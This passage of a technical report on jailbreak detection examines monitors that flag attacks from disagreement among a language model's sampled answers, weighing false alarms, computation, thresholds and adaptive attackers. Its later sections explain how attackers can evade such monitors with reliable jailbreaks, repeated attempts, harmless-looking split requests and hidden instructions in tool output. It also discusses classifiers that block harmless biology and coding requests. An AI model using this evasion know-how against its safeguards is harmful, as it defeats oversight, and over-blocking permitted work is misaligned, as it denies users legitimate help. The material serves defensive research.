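Either outcome is plausible because training can change the balance between complying and refusing in two ways. It might push every attack towards refusal by a similar amount. For example, lowering the log-odds of compliance by 4 would reduce the success rate of a jailbreak that works 99% of the time to about 65%, and that of one that works 50% of the time to about 2%. The strongest attacks would then produce more disagreement than before. BCT and the on-policy method, which train towards refusals, could have this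 effect.

Training might instead exaggerate whatever the model already tends to do. For example, tripling the log-odds that a jailbreak works would raise a 73% success rate to 95% and lower a 27% success rate to 5%. Sampled outputs would disagree less in both cases. A reward for confidence could have this effect, since it reinforces the more confident answer whether or not that answer is a refusal.

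Researchers could settle much of this with existing test sets. Irpan and colleagues' figures imply that about 31 of 1,068 ClearHarm attacks and 171 of 2,040 WildguardTest attacks still worked on Gemini after BCT. Sampling each of these 20 times would take only about 4,000 answers. If most of the prompts produced both refusals and compliance, that would support the first outcome, and if most produced only compliance, that would support the second.

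Researchers would need to develop new attacks against the models before and after training, in addition to using the old ones, because attackers will look for attacks that work on the trained model. They would then need to compare the full range of compliance probabilities instead of the average success rate. Shen and colleagues' models are good candidates, since 11% to 29% of RandomSearch attacks still succeeded on the two trained Qwen models. Measuring disagreement at several points during that training would also show whether it disappears before the successful attacks do.

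## What would false alarms and extra computation cost?

Researchers often test detectors on roughly equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts. In real use, nearly all requests are harmless, so even a low false alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than correct ones. A spread monitor also generates several extra answers for every request it checks, and almost all of that computation goes to harmless requests.

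### One jailbreak in a thousand requests

Suppose a service handles 1 million requests a day, and 1,000 of them are jailbreaks. The share of alarms that are correct is

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of requests that are jailbreaks, r is recall and f is the false alarm rate. The table assumes a recall of 98%. The last column shows how many people it would take to review every alarm, at five minutes per alarm and eight hours per person per day.

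| False alarm rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 980 | 249,750 | 0.4% (1 in 256) | About 2,600 |
| 1% | 980 | 9,990 | 9% | About 114 |
| 0.1% | 980 | 999 | 50% | About 21 |

The first row matches SENTRY, whose threshold is set to flag a quarter of harmless answers. SENTRY caught 98% of attacks on two of the Llama models. Rubenbauer and colleagues chose this threshold because it catches more attacks and can be set without any attacks to test on. SENTRY's search for refusal phrases wouldn't reduce these false alarms much, because ordinary helpful answers rarely contain such phrases.

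Reducing false alarms matters much more than improving recall. Halving a 1% false alarm rate would remove about 5,000 false alarms a day, while perfect recall would add only 20 correct ones.

The figure of one jailbreak in 1,000 requests is an assumption. With a 1% false alarm rate, precision would be about 50% if one request in 100 were a jailbreak, and 1% if it were one in 10,000. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence about the real rate, from a month of running Anthropic's newest safety classifiers on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The classifiers look for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and they flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. That count includes false alarms, so if the classifiers caught most of the real attempts, such attempts made up at most about one query in 2,000. Jailbreaks aimed at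 other subjects, such as fraud or hacking, would add to that.

### Which harmless requests get varied answers?

Creative requests can cause false alarms because ten poems on one subject all differ. Ambiguous questions can also cause them. A model asked how long the flight to Portland takes may assume Oregon in one sample and Maine in another. Samples may also take different sides on contested questions, such as whether a city should ban cars from its center.

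Sampled answers often disagree even on factual questions. An alarm triggered by any disagreement would have flagged more than 90% of the TruthfulQA questions in Liu's entailment test. It would also have flagged 19% of Arana and colleagues' cases, even though they compared only short extracted answers, such as a number or a letter.

Hard benign prompts cause a different kind of disagreement, because the model may refuse them only some of the time. Most of the test cases come from XSTest and the larger OR-Bench. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, give the example of a shop owner who asks which common shoplifting methods to look out for. Another prompt is about Harry Potter's criminal history. Detectors that react to words associated with crime or violence tend to flag such prompts. A spread monitor doesn't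 use a word list, but it will flag these prompts whenever the model refuses them inconsistently.

Operators can't work out from published refusal rates how often samples for a harmless prompt will include both refusals and answers. Before consistency training, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 10.5% of the harmless XSTest prompts that Irpan and colleagues tested. If every prompt had the same 10.5% chance of refusal, a set of five samples would be mixed 43% of the time. If the model always refused the same 10.5% of prompts and always answered the rest, no set would be mixed. The true rate could be anywhere between 0% and 43%.

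Some detectors handle these prompts well, unlike the entropy trend in a model's middle layers. One, built by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, compares the model's internal representation of a prompt with those of harmless reference prompts, and tracks how the prompt's nearest neighbors change from layer to layer. On Llama 2 7B, it caught 95% of jailbreaks while flagging 5% of ordinary harmless prompts and 2% of hard benign ones.

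### Who bears the errors?

An average false alarm rate can hide frequent false alarms for a few groups of users. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is an example, although its safeguards classify content rather than measure disagreement among sampled outputs. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable model answers it. At the launch in June 2026, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Independent testers, however, found that the rate varied widely between benchmarks, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports a rate of 100% for ProgramBench.

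The safeguards affected biology most, and this was deliberate. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked so that people in other fields could use it sooner. The false alarms affected students, doctors, and people trying to understand a lab result or a symptom. An August update cut biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model by about 85%, but that model still handles virology, toxicology and molecular design. People working on AI were also affected, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that they might see more false positives while the company refined those classifiers.

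A spread monitor's false alarms would fall more often on novelists, people looking for ideas, people who ask vague questions, and anyone whose legitimate work makes the model refuse inconsistently. If false alarms were independent, a person who sends 20 harmless requests in a day would have a 95% chance of at least one at JailGuard's false-alarm rate of 14%, an 18% chance at a rate of 1%, and a 1% chance at 0.05%.

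### An audit of five deployed classifiers

Punjabi examined how well five existing jailbreak detectors control false alarms: Granite Guardian, WildGuard, OpenAI Moderation, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 4. Punjabi treated each decision as a test of the null hypothesis that the prompt is harmless, so a false alarm means rejecting that hypothesis when it is true. The test prompts were paraphrases of 150 harmless prompts from XSTest and the hard part of OR-Bench.

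At their default thresholds, the classifiers rejected between 5% and 92% of the harmless paraphrases. These paraphrases resemble harmful prompts, so everyday traffic would trigger fewer false alarms. Even so, with a range this wide, an operator can't assume that a detector's default threshold will keep false alarms low.

The audit also tested whether scores depend on wording. If a prompt and its paraphrases have the same meaning, each should be equally likely to get the highest score, a property called exchangeability. With 19 paraphrases, for example, the original should rank first one time in 20. Dividing its rank by 20 gives a p-value, and over many prompts the p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. They were uneven for all five classifiers, and the largest gap between the observed and expected distributions ranged from 13 to 28 percentage points across classifiers.

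Punjabi then used the paraphrases to set a separate threshold for each prompt. False alarms on harmless content fell to between 11% and 23%, but detection on JailbreakBench also fell, from 36–100% to 10–42%. Llama Guard 4 detected 42% of the harmful prompts. The other four classifiers detected only 10% to 14%, no better than the rate at which the calibrated classifiers flagged harmless ones. One likely reason is that a plainly harmful request doesn't stand out from its own paraphrases if they are just as harmful. Even so, much of the detection at the default thresholds evidently required a high false alarm rate.

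### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

Punjabi also proposes a simpler variant based on split-conformal calibration, a standard statistical method. An operator could apply the method to a spread score in four steps:

1. Collect n harmless requests from recent traffic and calculate their spread scores, using the same model, sample size, temperature and grouping method as the monitor.
2. Choose the highest acceptable false alarm rate, α.
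3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest, and use the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.
4. Raise an alarm only when a new score is above the threshold.

With 999 harmless requests and a 1% limit on false alarms, the threshold is the 990th score, counting from the lowest. If a new harmless request comes from the same kind of traffic, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places when ranked with the other 999. It therefore has at most a 1% chance of landing in the top ten, above the threshold, and ties can only lower that chance. A limit of 1% needs at least 99 harmless requests, 0.1% needs at least 999, and 0.05% needs at least 1,999.

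The guarantee covers only false alarms, so a spread monitor could meet it while catching almost no jailbreaks. If every sampled response to a jailbreak is either a standard refusal or the same compliant answer, the semantic entropy can't exceed 0.69 nats. Once more than 1% of harmless requests score above 0.69, a threshold that allows 1% false alarms will tend to be at or above that level, and the monitor will miss every jailbreak of this kind.

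The share of harmless requests that score above 0.69 nats is probably higher than that. The released chat version of Qwen3-14B averaged 0.83 nats on Liu's TruthfulQA questions. The maximum score for ten samples is 2.30, so at least 8% of the questions must have scored above 0.69. Liu grouped the answers by wording, which inflates the scores, but a service that also handles stories and brainstorming would see many more high scores.

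A more promising option is to classify each sampled answer as a refusal or compliance and calculate only H(p), the part of the entropy that comes from the mix of refusals and compliance. Ten different poems written for the same prompt would then score zero, because all ten comply. Most of the remaining false alarms would come from benign prompts that the model sometimes refuses and from classifier errors.

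The guarantee also covers only the average false-alarm rate across all harmless traffic. A monitor could flag 0.1% of most people's requests and 20% of a novelist's and still stay under 1% overall. Separate thresholds for creative writing, coding and other uses would help, if each has enough calibration data. The operator would have to recalibrate whenever the model or its typical uses changed.

Setting a threshold for each prompt, as in the main version of Punjabi's method, would take far too much computation for spread. The smallest possible p-value with m paraphrases is 1/(m + 1), so a 1% limit needs at least 99 paraphrases. With ten sampled answers for each paraphrase and for the original, checking one request would require generating 1,000 answers.

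### The price of ten answers

A monitor that samples ten answers in addition to the one it delivers needs eleven generations per request. This takes a little less than eleven times the usual computation, because the model can process the prompt once and reuse the stored results for every sample. Jaiswal and colleagues estimate that their voting defense takes three to five times the usual computation, and consider it impractical for high-throughput systems. They also estimate that having a second model check one answer could double the response time.

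The monitor must then compare the answers, which form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, or 45 for ten samples and 190 for twenty. Checking entailment in both directions takes two model calls per pair, so up to 90 calls for ten samples and 380 for twenty. Semantic entropy needs far fewer when most answers agree, but measures such as kernel language entropy need every pair. Embeddings are less sensitive to negation but need much less computation, because the model processes each answer only once and the resulting vectors are quick to compare.

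Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a linear probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. At the same rate of roughly two operations per parameter, the 27-billion-parameter model itself needs about 54 billion operations to write one token. Generating ten extra answers therefore takes more than a million times as much computation as running the probe on one.

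Comparing samples can also delay the answer. The samples can run in parallel, but the monitor can't finish the comparison until the slowest one is done. Most chat services stream an answer, showing each word as the model writes it. At 50 tokens per second, a 500-token answer takes ten seconds. A monitor that compares complete answers must either make the user wait those ten seconds for the first word or let the user read the answer before deciding whether it is safe. Cunningham and colleagues' classifiers avoid this problem by scoring the text as the model produces it, so they can stop a harmful answer partway through.

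An operator could reduce both the extra computation and the delay by sampling only the first 30 tokens of each answer. Ten samples would then take 300 tokens, less than one full answer, and delay the first word by about 0.6 seconds plus the time needed to compare the samples. This would miss refusals that follow an agreeable opening, and it saves little with reasoning models, which may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before the answer begins.

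### What deployed classifiers cost

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers learn from synthetic examples based on written rules about what the model may and may not help with. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals.

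The current version applies a linear probe to all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a second classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the whole system adds roughly 1% to Claude Opus 4's computation. The table compares four designs that Cunningham and colleagues tested. A jailbreak counts as serious here if it drew detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

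| Design | Computation relative to the older design | Queries refused | Serious jailbreaks per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers (older design) | 100% | 0.073% | 0.019 |
| One classifier that reads both sides | 150% | 0.038% | 0.009 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.009 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.005 |

Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop, which is correct relative to the 0.38% reported in 2025, but the drop from the older design's 0.073% in the table is only about a third. Anthropic also calls 0.05% the refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper counts all refused queries, so the false alarm rate is lower if some of those refusals were correct. The probe-based system's figure in the last column is less certain than it looks because it comes from a single jailbreak in about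 198,000 attempts.

On 1 million requests, this system would refuse about 500 in total, while a spread monitor with a 1% false alarm rate would wrongly flag nearly 10,000. The comparison somewhat favors the classifiers, because they look for only a narrow set of dangers, while a spread monitor is meant to cover every subject.

Deployed classifiers aren't always this sparing. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic deliberately sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It made this "safety margin" much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. After Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks their technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flags routine coding and debugging more often.

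### Resampling only the suspicious requests

A staged system could make repeated sampling affordable. A cheap check would score every request, and the monitor would sample extra answers only for the suspicious ones. The average cost per request is then

c₁ + e × c₂

where c₁ is the cost of the first check, e is the share of requests sent on, and c₂ is the cost of the second check. In Cunningham and colleagues' earlier two-stage design, the first classifier cost a third as much as the second and sent on about 10% of traffic, so it accounted for about 77% of the total cost. Replacing it with a probe removed most of that expense.

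With resampling, the second stage would instead account for most of the extra computation. If the probe forwarded 5.5% of requests and each needed ten extra answers, the system would generate 55% more text. Keeping the increase to 1% would mean resampling only one request in 1,000. That equals the share of requests that are jailbreaks in the example above, so the probe would have to be almost perfect.

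Staging reduces false alarms but also misses some attacks. Suppose the first check sends on 95% of jailbreaks and 5.5% of harmless requests, and the spread monitor then flags half of the jailbreaks and 20% of the harmless requests it receives. If 1,000 of 1 million requests were jailbreaks, the system would catch 475 of them and raise about 11,000 false alarms, for a precision of 4%. The 20% figure may be too low, because a check for dangerous topics would send on many hard benign prompts, which models refuse inconsistently.

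The operator could also use the second stage's computation to judge content. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic does this with very little extra computation. After each answer, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation. Claude has already processed the conversation, so the assessment takes only a few more tokens. On Fable 5, with a 1% false alarm rate, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with that classifier, which can itself be wrong. The team also reports that, since June, the method has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

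Spread could still be worth adding if it caught attacks that the other checks miss. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and an external classifier worked better together than two external classifiers did, because their scores were less correlated. Their production system gives the probe's score a weight of 0.55 and the classifier's 0.45. None of the systems they compared sampled extra answers, but an operator could test spread by adding it as a third score and measuring how many more jailbreaks the system catches at the same false alarm rate.

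### Blocking, logging and review

The right threshold depends on what happens after an alarm. An alarm multiplies the odds that a request is a jailbreak by r/f, the recall divided by the false alarm rate. For SENTRY in the first example, r/f is 0.98 / 0.25, or about 4, so an alarm raises the odds from 1:999 to about 1:255.

Suppose that letting a jailbreak through does 100 times as much harm as blocking a harmless request. Blocking is then worthwhile once the odds that a request is a jailbreak reach 1 to 100, which requires a monitor's recall to be about 10 times its false alarm rate. SENTRY and JailGuard both fall short, with JailGuard's ratio at about 6 in its developers' tests. A monitor with 98% recall and a 1% false alarm rate would easily meet the requirement, even though 91% of its alarms would be wrong. These conclusions depend heavily on the assumed 100-to-1 harm ratio, which might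 be far too low for biological weapons and too high for song lyrics.

Sending a flagged request to a weaker model disrupts the user less than refusing it, so it can justify a lower threshold for flagging. Escalating the request to a second check disrupts the user even less. Anthropic makes this argument for its own probe, where many false alarms are acceptable because users never notice them.

Staffing limits how many alarms people can review. At five minutes per alarm, 20 reviewers can handle 1,920 alarms a day, so the operator could rank requests by score and send reviewers the top 1,920. Self-assessment supports this ranking by giving each conversation a priority score. But ranking by semantic entropy would put requests for poems near the top, and reviewers would spend much of their time on them.

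Logging suits a noisy signal better, because the operator can wait for several alarms from the same account. If false alarms were independent and occurred on 1% of harmless requests, a person who sent 20 requests would have about a 0.1% chance of three or more. An attacker who sent 20 jailbreaks, each with a 41% chance of an alarm, would almost certainly reach three. In practice, false alarms aren't independent, because people tend to repeat the same kinds of request, so a novelist who asks for 20 different plot ideas could easily collect more alarms than the attacker.

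## What happens when the attacker knows that spread is being measured?

Most tests of spread monitors use attacks designed without the monitor in mind. An adaptive attacker knows which monitor is in use and designs the attack to evade it. A spread monitor treats consistent answers as safe, and an attacker also wants consistent answers, so evading the monitor need not make the attack less effective.

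### Reliable attacks look safe

Suppose, as in the two-outcome model, that a jailbreak gets a compliant answer with probability p and that all compliant answers share a meaning. The monitor draws five samples and blocks the exchange if any of them disagree. This lowers the attacker's chance of success from p to p⁵, because all five samples must comply. Both probabilities rise with p, so the same jailbreak is best with or without the monitor.

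If a monitor judges content instead of measuring spread, and catches a share c of harmful answers, the attacker succeeds with probability p(1 − c). A more reliable jailbreak then produces more successes but also more alarms, because the monitor detects the harmful answers themselves. To avoid alarms, the attacker needs a harmful answer that the monitor doesn't classify as harmful.

The table gives the chance that a harmful answer reaches the attacker.

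| Compliance probability | No monitor | Spread monitor, five samples | Judge that catches 80% of harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30% | 0.2% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 3% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 59% | 18% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 95% | 20% |

The spread monitor does better than the judge until p reaches about 0.67, and worse above that. An attacker who knows about the spread monitor has good reason to aim for a higher p.

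Content judges have weaknesses too. The 80% in the table isn't fixed, because an attacker can look for harmful answers that the judge tends to miss. Detection also depends on what the judge examines. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor configurations on transcripts of AI agents using tools. In some of the attacks, a tool returned text containing hidden malicious instructions. Monitors that judged the conversation's content detected these attacks with an AUROC of only 0.52, while monitors that judged the agent's own actions reached 0.99.

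Attackers may also be able to influence uncertainty directly. *Jailbreaks for Black-Box Uncertainty Quantification in Large Reasoning Models* (Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which adversarial prompts made models appear over- or underconfident. The paper's own experiments use only harmless questions.

### Is it harder to get answers that are both harmful and uniform?

One reply is that the attacker now needs both a harmful answer and samples that agree, and detailed answers rarely match completely. If compliant answers split evenly between two meanings, five of them will all agree only 6% of the time, so the attacker's chance of success at p = 0.99 falls from 95% to about 6%.

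But harmless answers vary in the same way, so a monitor this sensitive would raise false alarms on a large share of ordinary traffic. The operator could avoid many of these by measuring only the mix of refusals and compliance, as suggested earlier for poems. Differences among compliant answers would then no longer count, so the attacker's chance would return to 95%.

Reliable jailbreaks also exist without anyone optimizing for uniform answers, as the earlier estimates for ADV-LLM showed.

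The operator can also disturb the prompt in ways the attacker can't predict, as SmoothLLM and JailGuard do. The jailbreak then has to work on many versions of the prompt. If each random change has a 20% chance of breaking it, it works on all eight versions only 17% of the time. If the chance is 5%, it works on all eight 66% of the time. Random changes therefore force the attacker to find a more reliable jailbreak, but a sufficiently reliable one still gets through. They do little against jailbreaks that work through their meaning, as JailGuard's misses showed.

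### Which detectors have faced adaptive attacks?

Two of the uncertainty-based detectors described earlier have not been tested against adaptive attacks. Rubenbauer and colleagues say SENTRY is limited by its assumption that attackers won't optimize their prompts to evade entropy-based detection. They acknowledge that publishing the method could help attackers evade it, and suggest combining its score with other signals. *What Intermediate Layers Know* leaves adaptive attacks to future work.

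Lin, Niu and colleagues tested adapted attacks in *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection* (May 2026). Their detector disturbs the embeddings of the prompt's tokens inside the model, not the text. Because automated attacks usually need several rounds of revision to succeed, the researchers infer that working jailbreaks are rare and fragile, so a small disturbance should bring the refusal back.

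The detector searches for such a disturbance:

1. It selects tokens to disturb, using the last token of the prompt and randomly chosen ones.
2. It moves a token's embedding in stages towards each of a few "anchor" embeddings, which the researchers found by examining about 1,000 disturbances that had produced refusals. After each move, it checks whether the model refuses.
3. If the model never refuses, it tries noise of random strength, narrowing the range when the output turns into gibberish.
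4. It flags the prompt as soon as one disturbance produces a refusal, and passes the prompt if the search budget runs out.

This check is stricter than a majority vote, because a single refusal is enough to flag a prompt. If each disturbance independently had a 5% chance of producing a refusal, a jailbreak would go undetected through 50 of them only 8% of the time. By the same arithmetic, a harmless prompt with a 1% chance of refusal per disturbance would be flagged about 40% of the time. Harmless prompts also take the most computation to check, since the search ends early only when the model refuses.

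The detector caught 87% to 100% of successful jailbreaks from four of the five attacks tested, and 52% to 68% from the fifth, AutoDAN-Turbo. It flagged at most 2% of prompts in two sets of ordinary instructions.

The researchers then adapted PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo to target the model with its detector in place. The table gives attack success rates.

| Model and attack | No defense | Detector, ordinary attack | Detector, adapted attack |
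|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B, PAIR | 69% | 0% | 2% |
| Vicuna 13B, AutoDAN-Turbo | 75% | 26% | 33% |
| Llama 2 7B, PAIR | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B, AutoDAN-Turbo | 31% | 10% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, PAIR | 31% | 4% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, AutoDAN-Turbo | 60% | 29% | 30% |

Adapting the attacks raised their success rates by at most seven percentage points, which supports the researchers' claim that the detector is robust. However, the adapted AutoDAN-Turbo still succeeded about half as often as it did with no defense. PAIR's result on Llama 2 is uninformative because the attack never worked on that model.

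The adapted attacks may also have been weak. Against SmoothLLM on Qwen2.5, the adapted AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded 49% of the time, compared with 53% for the ordinary version. An attacker who knows the defense can always fall back on the ordinary attack, so a well-adapted attack should do at least as well, apart from chance. The tests covered only two attack methods and three older models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The false alarm tests used ordinary instructions, but searching for any refusal is most likely to raise false alarms on hard benign prompts.

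In tests with the ordinary attacks, the content classifier GuardReasoner caught 65% to 76% of AutoDAN-Turbo jailbreaks, matching or beating the embedding detector on every model, but it also flagged 24% and 38% of the prompts in the two sets of ordinary instructions. Llama Guard 3, another content classifier, flagged no more than 4% of those prompts but caught only 18% to 49% of the jailbreaks. The main adaptive comparison included neither classifier, so it doesn't show whether judging content would have worked better against adaptive attacks.

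### Repeated attempts

A monitor that scores each interaction separately can't connect one attempt with the next. When a jailbreak fails and the model refuses every time, a spread monitor raises no alarm, so the attacker can try another prompt. If each attempt independently has a probability u of producing a harmful answer without an alarm, the chance of at least one such answer in K attempts is

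1 − (1 − u)^K

Nguyen and colleagues use this formula to show how repeated attempts increase risk. At u = 0.01, 90 attempts give a 60% chance of success.

An attacker can also divide a harmful task into requests that each look harmless. The harmful tasks in Pramod and colleagues' benchmark consist of 3 to 13 such requests, with a median of seven. If the model treats each request as harmless, it will comply every time, and its sampled outputs will show no mix of refusals and compliance. A judge that reads each request on its own could miss the attack too.

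*Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* (ICML 2026) proposes testing prompts in batches. A two-sample test checks whether two sets of data plausibly come from the same distribution, in this case a batch of incoming prompts and a reference set known to contain no attacks. The test compares the model's hidden states on the two sets and identifies the features that differ most. It detected attacks in a set of Llama 3 jailbreaks significantly better than standard two-sample tests.

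Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, give a more detailed example for a different threat, in which someone sends a model many queries in order to train a copy of it. Their detector converts each query into an embedding and calculates the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD²):

MMD² = average similarity within batch A + average similarity within batch B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

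If all three averages are 0.6, the result is zero. If the similarity between the batches falls to 0.5, the result is 0.2. The researchers set the alarm threshold by comparing batches of harmless queries with each other, so they needed no examples of attacks.

With 1,500 queries per batch, the detector flagged 0.3% of harmless batches. It caught 59% of batches in which 5% of queries were attacks, 93.7% at a share of 10%, and all of them at 25% or more. In a separate test on five of the fourteen datasets, reducing the batch size from 1,500 queries to 100 lowered detection at the 5% share from 74.4% to 1.2%.

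Dilution would be a serious problem for detecting jailbreaks. If one request in 1,000 is a jailbreak, as in the earlier cost example, a batch of 1,500 requests contains only one or two, while a 5% share would be 75. To reach 5%, an operator would probably have to group traffic by account or by linked accounts, but many accounts send too few requests to fill a large batch.

The reference set also has to be free of attack queries. When they made up 1% of it, detection at the 5% share fell from 59.7% to 31.0%. When they made up 5% of it, the detector flagged 62.7% of harmless batches.

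Liu and colleagues also tested query sets chosen to resemble normal traffic more closely. When attack queries made up 5% of the batch, detection fell from 84% to 70% or 78%, depending on the method, but it stayed at 100% when they made up at least 10%. The copied model's accuracy fell from 76% to 67%, so trying to evade detection left the attacker with a worse copy. This supports the argument that pursuing two goals is harder than pursuing one, but only by analogy, because copying a model takes many informative queries and a jailbreak may need to work only once.

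Testing an account's requests as a batch could also make spread scores more useful. A single score of zero looks safe, but an account whose requests almost all score zero might differ clearly from normal traffic. A two-sample test can detect unusually low spread as well as unusually high spread. Someone who asks only simple factual questions could produce the same pattern, so the operator would still need to check what the account was asking.

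### What a fair adaptive test would report

The evaluation should state what the attacker knows, including the number of samples, the alarm threshold and whether the attacker can see alarms. It should count a success only when a harmful answer reaches the user without an alarm. Otherwise, an attack could appear to evade the monitor just by making the model produce nonsense. Nguyen and colleagues recommend using a judge that did not guide the attack for the final evaluation, and checking that judge's decisions against independent labels.

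The number of attempts matters as much as the success rate. Nguyen and colleagues recommend plotting success against the number of attempts and giving the unmodified request the same number of tries. Zero successes in 100 independent attempts is still consistent with a success rate of about 3%, which would give an attacker a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts. For a spread monitor, researchers should also resample every successful jailbreak to check whether the ones that evade detection succeed most reliably.

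*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) found that the best single setting of an attack missed vulnerable prompts that other settings exposed. An evaluation should therefore test several variants of an attack and report how many requests succeed under at least one of them, along with the results for each type of attack.

Researchers need to measure false alarms at the same threshold, using realistic traffic. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) retested the detector that tracks a prompt's nearest neighbors from layer to layer, along with three others that read a model's internal signals. With its threshold set to allow 5% false alarms on a curated set of instructions, the nearest-neighbor detector flagged 12% to 27% of harmless prompts from real users in ToxicChat, depending on the model. A threshold too strict for actual use makes the attacker's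 task unrealistically hard. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* addresses part of this problem by setting its detector's threshold on XSTest, which includes hard benign prompts. Its analysis also covers adaptive GCG attacks.

Timing matters too, because an alarm that comes after the user has read a harmful answer can't prevent the harm. Pramod and colleagues credit a monitor only if its first alarm comes between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the harmful task. By this measure, every monitor they tested did poorly on tasks split into harmless-looking requests, even though the best had an AUROC of 0.95 when timing didn't count.

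Finally, the test should include a content judge with the same computing budget and false alarm rate as the spread monitor. The attacker should know as much about one monitor as the other and have the same number of attempts against each.
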